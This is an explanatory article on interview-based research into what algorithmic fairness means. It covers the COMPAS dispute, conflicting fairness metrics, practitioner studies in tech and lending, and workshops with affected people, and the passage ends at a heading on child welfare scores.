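# Interview studies of what algorithmic fairness means to practitioners and affected people

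## Why people disagree about algorithmic fairness, and why researchers ask them

Algorithmic fairness is the question of whether a computer system's outputs treat people and groups justly. It comes up wherever software helps decide who gets a job, a place in a health programme or release before trial, and people disagree about what fairness requires. Some researchers study it by measuring a system's outputs. Others interview practitioners, whose jobs involve building, testing, buying, regulating or using such systems, and affected people, meaning those the systems make or inform decisions about, portray or serve. The best-known dispute in the field, over an American tool called COMPAS, shows most clearly why researchers interview people about what looks like a statistical question.

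COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) gives a criminal defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. A company called Northpointe sold it, and judges use the scores when they decide, for example, whom to release before trial. In 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation by a non-profit newsroom, concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. A companion piece, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, sets out the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial and matched them with later criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending (leaving out traffic tickets and a few other things). For the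 7,214 defendants with two years of records, the published rates by race were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the top two rows. Northpointe replied that the scores predicted equally well for both groups, and the bottom row roughly supports this. Chouldechova (2017) recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that academic critics of ProPublica made a similar defence.

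People also disputed the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had built their dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the bottom row of the table, because the share of flagged people who reoffend depends on the overall rate, but it makes little difference to the top two rows. The gap that ProPublica complained about therefore remains after the correction, and both sides could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether COMPAS was fair.

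### Putting fairness into a number

A fairness metric is a formula that expresses one idea of fairness as a number, usually by comparing groups. Three of these ideas and their metrics come up often.

Selection-rate parity requires a system to pick the same share of each group, whether for a job or for a high-risk label. Departures from parity are usually measured by the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, part of US employment guidelines dating from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination,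 discussed how adverse impact law applies to hiring software. The agency has since removed that document from its website, as the National Law Review noted.

The rule itself may be rescinded. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. When the Justice Department announced the opinion, it said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its part of the guidelines, taking effect in January 2027. But Title VII remains in force, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that, whatever happens to the guidelines, employers will remain liable for disparate impact,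 meaning a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

Equal error rates, an idea ProPublica used, require a system to make mistakes about each group equally often. The two rates to compare are the false positive rate, which is the share wrongly flagged among people who do not have the predicted outcome, and the false negative rate, which is the share missed among people who do.

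Equal predictive value requires that a flag mean the same thing whoever gets it. Among the people a tool flags, the same share of each group should turn out to have the predicted outcome. This was Northpointe's idea. (A close relative, calibration, applies the same test at every score and not just above a cutoff.)

### Why the metrics conflict

A system usually can't have all three, though each sounds like something a fair system ought to have. A made-up example shows why. A tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people and flags some of them as likely to reoffend.

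| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

A flag is equally informative to a judge whether the person is in group A or group B, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The tool also fails selection-rate parity. It leaves 50% of group A and 70% of group B unflagged, so the impact ratio is 0.71 if going unflagged counts as being selected.

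Suppose the vendor tries to close the gap in false positive rates by lowering group A's rate to 17% while keeping the predictive value at 60%. The tool can then make only about 86 false flags and 129 correct ones in group A. It would catch 26% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of group B's, so the gap would move from false positives to false negatives. Raising group B's false positive rate to 40% instead is impossible at the same predictive value, because it would take 280 false flags and 420 correct ones, and group B has only 300 reoffenders.

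The source of the problem is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted: 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Write $p$ for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then in a group of $N$ people there are $\text{FPR}\,(1-p)N$ false flags and $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ correct ones. The first number divided by the second must equal $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, because that is just what predictive value means. Rearranging gives the equation at the centre of Chouldechova's paper:

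$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the tool makes no false flags. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova gives base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so at any cutoff where the predictive values matched, at least one of the two error rates would differ between the groups.

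The theorem does not make the whole published gap inevitable. With reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and equal predictive values and false negative rates, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. In ProPublica's figures it is 1.9 times, mostly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. The theorem shows that a gap must exist somewhere, but how large it is and who bears it depend partly on choices such as where to set the cutoff.

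Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version that covers scores as well as flags. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a panel of human judges as well as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not mean to recommend how to settle conflicts between the definitions.

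### What the disagreement is about

Mathematics does not determine which fairness metric to use, so people have to choose, and this choice is their most visible disagreement. Predictive value matters most to people who use the scores, while error rates matter most to the people being scored. ProPublica made this point in its response to Northpointe, arguing that the tool's customers are mainly judges and that things look different to a defendant whom the tool has wrongly marked as a future criminal.

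Two later papers explain the COMPAS dispute differently. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) attribute it partly to confusion. Lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists mean different things by "fairness", and the debate went badly in part because people were unclear about which meaning they were assessing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue that the conflict is real because the two metrics express different values, and that presenting the choice between them as mathematics hides it from the people it is most likely to affect. Both explanations are probably right about some of the participants. But clearing up the confusion should end the argument, and the argument has continued even though precise definitions of both metrics have been in print since 2017 at the latest, which favours Jacobs and Wallach's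 explanation.

People also disagree about what the data represent. Risk of reoffending is a construct, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and researchers have to infer it from things they can observe. COMPAS and ProPublica both used arrests, but the police arrest some people who have committed no crime, and many crimes lead to no arrest. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the base rates in the arrest records will differ partly because of policing. If 200 of group B's 700 "non-reoffenders" had in fact reoffended without being caught, the group's true base rate would be 50%, the same as group A's. Every percentage in its column that relies on who reoffended would then be suspect, and no calculation on the table would reveal the problem.

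Jacobs and Wallach give a second example, from American health care, where the gap between the construct and the data is easier to check. Hospitals used software that was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs and select them for extra care, but it predicted patients' future costs instead. Black patients had often cost less than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. An auditor who tested only how well the software predicted costs could have missed the problem.

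Jacobs and Wallach's argument about measurement shows that arrests are a flawed stand-in for crime. Two people can therefore agree that equal error rates are the right metric and still disagree about whether a system has them, because they disagree about what counts as an error. Jacobs and Wallach also assert, about COMPAS, that a tool built on arrests can only make racist policing worse. Their measurement argument does not establish this, and it would take separate evidence to show how flawed arrests are as a stand-in for crime in Broward County, and for whom.

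Finally, some people object to using a scoring system at all. The metrics described so far compare how a tool treats the defendants it scores, which takes the use of a tool for granted. Adjusting the error rates will not satisfy someone who thinks a court should not hold a person in jail because of how similar people behaved in the past. Jacobs and Wallach allow for this view, holding that a measurement should not be used in a setting where it would compromise values that people wish to uphold. Defenders of risk scores can answer that the alternative is a judge's unaided opinion, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues gives them some support, since human judgement faces the same trade-offs. But this answer does not address complaints about who decides or whether a defendant can argue back.

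How a court uses the score also matters. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are meant to direct help to people at high risk, so being flagged may be a benefit. The same pattern of errors could be unjust in one court and a reasonable way to distribute support in another.

### Is fairness an essentially contested concept?

Papers on algorithmic fairness often explain this disagreement by calling fairness "essentially contested". The phrase comes from the philosopher Gallie, who wanted to explain in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) why arguments over words like "art" and "democracy" never end but aren't pointless. Gallie imagined a sport with no scoring and no referees. Each team has its own style of bowling, one relying on speed, another on direction, and each team's supporters insist that their team are "the champions" because it plays the game best. The supporters have real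 arguments and sometimes win people over, but no rule could settle the dispute.

Gallie's test for an "essentially contested concept" is stricter than the popularity of the phrase suggests. The concept must be a term of praise for an achievement. That achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently in importance, and be open to revision as circumstances change. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the word and have some grasp of their reasons. These five conditions define an essentially contested concept, but they don't distinguish it from a confusion in which people use one word for two things. Gallie added two more conditions to make that distinction. All sides must trace their use of the word to an original exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves on the exemplar's achievement. *When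 I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) also briefly warns that not every disputed concept qualifies.

Calling an algorithm fair is clearly praise. Fairness has several parts, which people rank differently, and the concept is open to revision. It is less clear whether each side understands the others. If Mulligan and colleagues are right about the COMPAS debate, some participants did not understand the other sides.

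Of Gallie's conditions, the shared exemplar is the hardest for algorithmic fairness to meet. Calibration comes from educational and psychological testing, the impact ratio comes from employment law, and ProPublica took its table of errors from a 2006 study of a work-release programme, so these are not obviously rival readings of one tradition. Gallie accepted art despite its several independent traditions, and fairness might qualify on the same terms. Social justice, one of his own examples, gets only two rival readings in his paper, that it means giving people what they merit or co-operating so that everyone has a decent life. There is some support for his condition that rivalry brings improvement, since the COMPAS dispute prompted the impossibility theorems.

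Fairness fits Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept loosely, and perhaps not completely. Jacobs and Wallach use the term in a weaker sense, for a concept with several understandings that vary with context and sometimes conflict, and fairness certainly fits that. This weaker sense is enough to justify interviewing people. Gallie's stricter version also raises the question of whether people on one side of a fairness dispute can describe what the other side cares about, which philosophical argument alone can't settle.

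### What an audit answers and what an interview answers

A quantitative audit measures differences in a system's outputs or errors between groups. In a typical one, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores, linked them to outcomes, sorted people into groups, decided what would count as a flag and as an error, and compared the rates. Each step involved a decision or a source of noise. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400 cases. It used the sheriff's categories for race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged, and three times as likely when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as a flag.

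Once an auditor has made those decisions, the result is a definite quantity that someone else can check, and other researchers can use the same data to study new questions. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), for example, used ProPublica's dataset to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else. An audit measures how large a difference is under a given definition, but the auditor decides, independently of the data, which definition to use and whether the difference is an injustice.

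Researchers can study those judgements by reading what the parties wrote. Hamilton (2019) did this for COMPAS in a qualitative analysis of how the two sides argued, and the first strategy listed is the choice of which classification error to discuss. But published rebuttals are limited as evidence because they were written to win an argument, and a reader cannot ask follow-up questions. Most people assessed by a system also never publish anything about it.

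A semi-structured interview follows a prepared list of topics but lets the interviewer pursue what comes up. An interviewer might ask a public defender to describe a case in which a score seemed unfair, and then ask what was unfair about it. The answer might be that the prediction was wrong, that it rested on arrests that should never have happened, or that the court had used a score at all. These are the same disagreements over metrics, data and whether the system should exist, and they call for different remedies. An audit would record the case as a false positive, or as a correct prediction if the police had wrongly arrested the defendant again.

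Researchers can use interviews to learn what a person means by fairness, what they would accept as evidence of bias, and why. Interviews cannot establish the false positive rate of COMPAS, and twenty conversations with public defenders will not show what share of public defenders hold a view. An audit may also find no gap in a system that the people affected report as unfair, or the reverse. Either result could be sound, depending on what the auditors and the people affected were each counting.

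Researchers began interviewing people about algorithmic fairness between about 2016 and 2019, when the COMPAS argument was most intense. They interviewed both the people who build and test algorithmic systems and the people affected by them.

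## What people who build and test systems say fairness means

Some of the first practitioners interviewed about fairness worked in the public sector. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) talked to staff who used machine learning (software that works out its own rules from examples) in fields such as predictive policing and detecting the mistreatment of children. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the difficulties these staff described often did not match the ones that academic papers on fairness assumed. Many of the staff were used to thinking about fairness but new to machine learning. Holstein and colleagues studied practitioners at commercial technology companies, who tended to have more experience with machine learning than with fairness.

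### Product teams before 2019

Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies. The teams' products included chatbots, web search, image captioning and automated essay scoring. The first six interviewees were product managers, who spoke for half an hour each. The other 29, who included engineers, data scientists and designers, spoke for 40 to 60 minutes each.

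The interviewers wanted to hear the product managers' own ideas of what would make a product fair, so they defined "fairness" only if a manager asked. Their definition covered any case where a system performs differently for different groups "in ways that may be considered undesirable", which still left the manager to decide which differences were undesirable. When a manager said that the team had never had a fairness problem, the interviewers asked whether one might exist undetected, and whether anything else about the product had surprised the team. Some managers then realised that they did have an example. Without these follow-up questions, the interviewers would have recorded those teams as having no fairness problems, when the managers may just have been calling the problems something else.

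In the longer interviews, the interviewers went through the stages of building a product, from collecting data to fixing faults. At each stage they asked about a real episode, such as a time when the team had discovered a fairness problem, and how the team had handled it. They then asked the interviewee to imagine being back in that situation with a magical oracle that would answer anything, and to say what they would ask it. Finally, they asked how the team tried to answer that question in real life. The interviewers used the oracle so that people would not limit themselves to needs they thought already had a solution.

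An engineer who worked on essay scoring wanted to ask the oracle how to find high-scoring essays by African American students without paying people to score every essay. The software needed such examples to learn from, and the team's data contained very few. A manager of a translation product wanted to know whether a complaint was a one-off or part of a severe problem, and wanted a hundred more examples to help persuade colleagues to act. Both wanted help with finding unfairness, proving it to other people and fixing it, and neither asked which definition of fairness was correct.

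Most interviewees said their teams tried to improve fairness mainly through the training data, the examples from which the software learns. Most academic work had instead treated the data as fixed and adjusted the model, the set of rules the software derives from the data. Teams also tended to learn of serious problems from customer complaints or the press. One software engineer said that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

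Several teams had searched the academic literature for a fairness metric and often found none that fitted their product. Selection rates and error rates suit systems that allocate something, such as jobs or release before trial, but many of the teams' products could instead harm people by how they portrayed them. One team's captioning software often labelled pictures of female doctors as nurses. The team fixed this by having it write "healthcare professional" for both. The original captions didn't deny anyone a job or a loan, so there was no selection rate to compare. The fix also shows that making such a product fairer can make it less informative, since the new captions say less about every picture, including those the software used to get right.

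What counted as fair varied from product to product, and people could disagree about it within a single product. A manager of web search described how a team tried to address image searches for "CEO" that returned mostly white men. When the team tested changes, many users objected because they saw the results as an objective picture of society and thought it unethical for the company to manipulate them. The manager thought there was also a strong argument for showing as many different kinds of image as possible, so that everyone could find something for them.

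Two interviewees raised points that an audit using a standard metric and a standard list of groups would miss. A manager of tutoring software compared it to a medicine, which people expect to work differently in different groups. The manager judged the product by what it did for students instead of testing each model for bias. Another interviewee thought that for software that marks writing, the groups to compare might be native and non-native speakers rather than the usual categories of ethnicity and gender.

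### How common these experiences were

Holstein and colleagues then ran an anonymous online survey to see how widely the themes applied beyond the 25 teams. They analysed answers from 267 people who worked on machine learning products. Respondents could tick options drawn from the interviews and add comments. They saw some questions only if their earlier answers made them relevant, so a few of the percentages are based on small numbers of people.

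| Theme in the interviews | Survey result | Share of respondents asked |
|---|---|---|
| Teams try to fix the data | 73% had tried collecting more training data | 21% (about 56 people) |
| Teams find problems late | 51% called it at least "very" accurate that they often found serious issues only after release | All |
| Teams lack suitable metrics | 23% called it at least "very" accurate that they had fairness metrics | 26% (about 69 people) |
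| Companies give fairness little priority | 21% said their team prioritised it "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all" | All |

The survey is good evidence that the problems raised in the interviews are not limited to a few unusual teams. It is much weaker as a measure of the industry, partly because people chose whether to answer it. The 23% figure for metrics represents about 16 people. The 73% figure doesn't quite test the interviewees' view that data was the most important place to intervene. It shows that collecting data was the remedy teams had tried most often, but they may also have tried others.

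These are historical results. They describe technology companies in about 2018, and only later interviews can show which parts still hold.

### Recommender systems and the researchers behind the metrics

For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and scientists in 2022, at seven companies that each had more than a billion customers a year. All 11 built recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, posts or job adverts a person sees. The interviewers first asked about a recent project and didn't mention fairness, to see how central it was to the way people described their work. When they later asked how much time each person spent on fairness, everyone said 10% or less. Most were neutral about spending more, and one of them said that improving other metrics brought the organisation more impact.

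Fairness had more meanings here than for COMPAS, because a recommender system serves two sets of people. Users might want equally good recommendations whatever group they belong to, while sellers and video-makers want a fair chance of being seen, and improving fairness for one side can harm the other. The engineers also worried about unfairness unrelated to race or sex. They wanted to stop popular items from becoming more popular simply because the system kept showing them. One engineer thought the system should rank a product lower if government subsidies had made it artificially cheap, since that was unfair to competitors. Even on race, the law gave them only partial guidance, because US law forbids racial discrimination in job recommendations but not in dating recommendations. The engineers therefore could not simply reuse one product's metric for the other.

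Most of the teams in the 2019 study had no fairness metrics, but these engineers made their own. They started with metrics from earlier projects, relying on intuition, and in a typical project wrote more than five new ones. They also kept finding problems after release, partly because of the kind of product they worked on. A team can test a credit model on old loans, but what people click on depends on what the system shows them, so old data are a poor guide to how users will respond to a new version.

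All 11 said their company had a team responsible for fairness. Practitioners in the earlier interviews had often pursued fairness on their own initiative and in their own time. But the fairness team usually joined a project only after release, and most of the engineers said they could decide whether to act on its advice. They much preferred working with the company's lawyers, who came in early and were clear when they said no.

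Yan and colleagues suggest that fairness teams could learn from this, and involving them earlier would probably help. But fairness teams may not be able to give equally clear answers. The engineers mostly asked the lawyers whether they could use particular data, which is a yes or no question. A fairness team has to say how large a difference among thousands of groups is too large, and which groups matter most.

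Academic researchers produce many of the metrics that these engineers found hard to use, and they have constraints of their own. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who research fairness. In the interviews, also from 2022, the scientists spent 60 to 90 minutes telling the story of their own work. Fahimi and colleagues studied what makes research "doable", an idea they took from Joan Fujimura's studies of cancer laboratories, where a problem became doable only when the experiment, the laboratory and the world outside it fitted together.

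For these scientists, the outside world included other computer scientists, regulators, and partners such as banks and insurers that supplied money and data. One professor had worked with a bank on a fair credit-scoring model. The researchers could have built several models that predicted default over different periods, but the bank's budget did not cover them. Another described an insurer that did not necessarily consider its current practice unfair but wanted to prepare for future legislation and perhaps influence it. Some scientists had tried to involve users in their studies but ran out of time.

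If this is typical, it helps explain why academic metrics so often fail to fit. A definition of fairness that needs only a dataset and a formula is easier to study within a three-year grant than one that requires long conversations with the people a system affects. Ten scientists, most of whom had collaborated on one EU-funded project, are not enough to show that it is typical. But their papers shaped the field (one early paper had more than 4,000 citations), so their constraints matter even if other researchers have different ones.

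### What the word means to developers now

In the most recent general study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) asked most directly about the meaning of fairness. They interviewed 26 people about projects in 23 countries. Most were engineers, data scientists and applied researchers, and the group averaged four and a half years of experience. The interviewers asked them what came to mind when they heard "fairness" in the context of software or AI, and then asked for an example from their own work.

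Twelve people defined fairness by the quality of the data, usually meaning that the data should be balanced and represent everyone. Ten defined it by the behaviour of the model, which should not depend on attributes such as gender. Four saw it as an ethical responsibility, and one of these, a software developer, said they had no way to quantify it. Some people gave more than one kind of answer. Their examples were often more precise than their definitions. An engineer in Ecuador had used American data to train software that recognised people, and it kept making mistakes about Black Ecuadorians. Someone who worked on a chatbot sent it the same question as if from a Christian and as if from a Muslim, and called it fair if the results were equal.

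Balanced data, the most popular definition, doesn't guarantee any of the metrics from the COMPAS dispute. In the made-up example of groups A and B, each group had 1,000 people, but the false positive rates were still 40% and 17%. Balancing the data can help when software was trained on too few examples of a group, which seems to be what went wrong in Ecuador, but not when the records are misleading, as arrest records may be.

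Some interviewees confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. But a model can be 80% accurate overall while being right about 95% of one group and only 50% of another group half the size. Of the 26 interviewees, 11 relied on general measures of performance to check fairness, 12 did little or no checking, and only three used metrics that compare groups or individuals.

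Boufaied and colleagues report that people's understanding became more nuanced during the interview. This was partly because the interviewers explained the idea when someone seemed unfamiliar with it. They said fairness meant not discriminating on the basis of attributes such as race, religion or gender, and gave an example. The person who had equated fairness with 80% accuracy then gave better answers. These later answers show that people can quickly apply a definition they are given. Their first answers are better evidence of what "fairness" meant to them at work before the interview.

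When asked how they weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 of the 26 interviewees described decisions in which fairness played no part. Six treated it as negotiable, and four put it first. Sixteen also said they gave new features priority over fairness, and one called fairness a cherry on top of the cake. A data science manager said fairness got lower priority unless it was an explicit product requirement. Product teams said similar things in 2019, but the two studies asked different questions of different kinds of people, so comparing their percentages would not show whether things have improved.

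### Lenders, who have had to do this for decades

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbid American lenders to discriminate, and lenders have used scoring systems for most of the time since. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors to find out how lenders comply. It is the first interview study of the people who do this work.

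The researchers wrote separate questions for lawyers, engineers and regulators. They asked lawyers what the law on disparate impact required of their organisation. They talked to engineers about "more fair models", and asked only near the end whether they knew the legal term, "less discriminatory alternatives", so that engineers could describe their work before they heard that term. They asked regulators what they had seen lenders do and, separately, what they expected lenders to do, which made it harder to present the rules as a description of what lenders actually did.

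Everyone who worked for a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair lending unit, and almost all believed they had to test their models for discrimination. Lenders usually began by sorting models by risk, giving the closest scrutiny to those used to decide who gets a loan and at what price. They then checked each model input for anything that recorded race or stood in for it. One former regulator had seen lists that marked inputs red, yellow or green, where red meant forbidden and yellow meant the input needed further review.

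After that, the lenders' methods differed because they did not agree on what disparate impact was. Some calculated impact ratios or compared the groups' average scores. One lawyer's institution looked up how often Black and white borrowers had defaulted in the past. It considered the model to have a low fair lending risk if the gap between the groups' predicted default rates was no larger than the gap between their past rates.

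Suppose that 15% of a lender's Black borrowers and 10% of its white borrowers have defaulted. A new model predicts the same rates, and the lender uses it to approve 49% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.7, so a lender that used the four-fifths threshold from employment law would investigate. The lawyer's institution would pass the model because its predictions don't widen the existing gap in default rates.

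Its reasoning was that a real difference in default rates is a business justification for a difference in lending. The law allows a lender to keep a practice that has a disparate impact if the practice "meets a legitimate business need", and avoiding loans that people won't repay is an obvious one. The position is close to Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, that a score is fair if it predicts equally well for each group.

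The comparison with past defaults is weak because default rates cover only people who received loans, on terms the lenders set. If Black borrowers had to pay higher interest than equally reliable white borrowers, some may have defaulted for that reason, and those defaults would then count as justification for the gap between the groups. The comparison also doesn't show whether another model could predict defaults just as well with a smaller gap.

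Many lenders looked for a fairer model when their tests showed a disparity, but their searches varied widely. The most common method was to remove one input at a time, retrain the model, and check whether the gap had shrunk. Several interviewees said that this no longer works for complex models, presumably because the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the original. At the other extreme, one lawyer's bank often did not test models built on ordinary credit data at all. The bank saw little value in testing them, partly because the lawyer was not sure what they would change in response.

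Fairness work also depended on how much model performance a firm would give up. Some firms would accept no loss, and one vendor described modellers who argued over the sixth decimal place. Another interviewee thought this inconsistent, because firms let a model's performance drop by 2.5% or 5% as the world changes before they retrain it, yet reject a smaller drop meant to reduce discrimination. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish how much loss a lender should accept. At the firms these people described, business executives made the final decision. An engineer explained that an executive could reject a fairer model as too expensive, but then took on all the legal risk of keeping the original.

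Lenders' fear of committing disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on race or another protected characteristic, also made it harder for them to avoid disparate impact. Many firms kept data on race away from the people who built the models, and some wouldn't let them see the test results. One engineer said developers would be told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another firm gave its developers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, in case they used 150 runs to work out the racial data. Black and colleagues think that firms exaggerate the legal danger.

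The testers often didn't have true data on race either. Lenders generally don't collect it except for mortgages, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, described this method in a 2014 paper. An engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other groups too.

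### Why regulators' visits mattered more than lawsuits

In employment, enforcement mostly begins when someone complains. Financial regulators can send examiners to inspect a lender even when they suspect nothing, and interviewees told Black and colleagues that these examinations were the main reason for their work. The lawyer whose institution compared models with past defaults said the institution wouldn't do the review without the legal risk, and that it searched for fairer models more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of worry about being sued. A vendor who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular testing there and thought insurers would do it only if required to.

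People's accounts of their own motives are not always reliable, but these are worth taking seriously because a compliance lawyer who wanted to flatter an employer would say that it cared about fairness, not that it was afraid of inspectors. Vendors gave similar accounts of the lenders they dealt with. However, the interviews can't separate the effect of examinations from other differences between banks and technology companies, such as banks' long experience of scoring people and their habit of documenting risk.

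Examinations also influenced how lenders worked. Because regulators never specified a test or an acceptable gap, some firms felt free to experiment with better methods. Others concentrated on producing a file that would satisfy an examiner. One interviewee, who had worked both as a regulator and as an engineer, said that many institutions wanted to appear to be making a credible search for a fairer model, rather than to find one. Some interviewees wished that the CFPB would just give them a number. A number would end some of the arguments with modellers, but firms that currently do more than the minimum might then do only enough to meet it.

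Since these interviews, the CFPB has finalised a rule that removes liability for disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It had already said in a memo that it would not supervise or enforce on bias "based solely on statistical evidence", which in practice largely ended its review of disparate impact. The rule does not settle whether the Act itself forbids disparate impact, and courts have consistently held that it does, so borrowers may still be able to sue. But the interviewees said they worried more about examiners than lawsuits. If they were right about their own motives, many lenders will now test less, which a new round of interviews could check.

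Those interviews would still not show how biased the lenders' decisions are. When people say that a product has no fairness problem, they are describing what their organisation has looked for. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, about half of respondents said that their team had never found a potential problem, but 80% of that half suspected that there were some. The lawyer whose bank often skipped the tests could explain in detail why the bank thought them unnecessary. That explanation is good evidence of how a bank decides what counts as discrimination and who makes that decision. To learn whether the bank turns down more Black applicants than it should, someone would have to obtain its lending decisions and choose a standard of fairness to judge them by.

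## What affected people say about unfair algorithms

People rejected by a lender do not see its tests and may not know that software helped make the decision. Researchers who interview affected people therefore often have to explain the subject before they can ask about it. Woodruff, Fox and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* by holding five-hour workshops.

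In the summer of 2016, the researchers, most of whom worked at Google, recruited 44 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area for five workshops. Two were for people with no college degree whose household income fell below the local living wage, one was for Black women, one for Black and mixed-race men and women, and one for Hispanic men and women. Each workshop began with an exercise about privilege and discrimination. The researchers then explained what algorithms are and how they can discriminate, using the word "discrimination" instead of "unfairness".

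Participants then discussed three scenarios. In the first, a man visiting a newspaper's website saw adverts for highly paid jobs, while a woman saw adverts for low-paid ones. In the second, a search engine's suggested searches seemed to portray Black men and children as criminals. In the third, an app for finding and reviewing restaurants left out businesses in neighbourhoods with high crime rates. For each scenario, participants spent ten minutes alone working out what they would do if they were in charge at the company, and then compared ideas. The researchers later interviewed 11 people who had seemed especially engaged, for about an hour each.

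Most participants had never heard of algorithmic unfairness, but they quickly connected it with discrimination they knew well, such as police stops and shop staff who followed them around. A few then realised they had experienced algorithmic unfairness themselves. One kept getting offers for credit cards aimed at people on low incomes, and felt that companies had "already labeled me as the low income person".

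Participants cared a great deal about how software portrayed people like them. One pointed out that a search for two Black teenagers brought up mugshots, while a search for white teenagers brought up boys playing basketball. Several worried about what their children would see. The product teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed had also noticed such harms, and complained that fairness metrics did not fit them.

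Participants differed more about causes. They blamed programmers, whom they assumed to be mostly privileged white men, as well as prejudiced users and the news media. Hardly anyone mentioned unrepresentative training data, which many developers in the study by Boufaied and colleagues thought of first. Most participants expected companies to act even when the prejudice came from users. A few disagreed, usually because of free speech or because they doubted that a company could keep up with every controversy.

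### Why small gaps sounded harmless

The same people were mostly untroubled by small percentage differences between groups, which they saw as natural imperfections that nobody could fix. One said, "I don't expect perfection, of course". Woodruff and colleagues do not say how small the differences were or how many people took this view, so it is unclear how large a gap must be before it starts to worry people.

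It should still concern anyone who publishes an audit, because small gaps can add up. Suppose a job application goes through five automated checks, each of which passes 90% of the men and 85% of the women who reach it. The impact ratio at each check is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But only 44% of the women get through all five, compared with 59% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.75. A woman who read an audit of only one check might reasonably conclude that she had nothing to worry about.

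Participants would sometimes be right to dismiss a small gap, since a difference of two percentage points in an audit of a few hundred people may be due to chance. But people can't tell from a percentage alone whether a gap is due to chance, happened only once or will recur at every stage. Auditors could help by reporting how many people a gap affects and how much it adds up to over repeated decisions. They should also be cautious about treating a lack of complaints as consent, since people may have thought the numbers were harmless.

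### Families and child welfare scores

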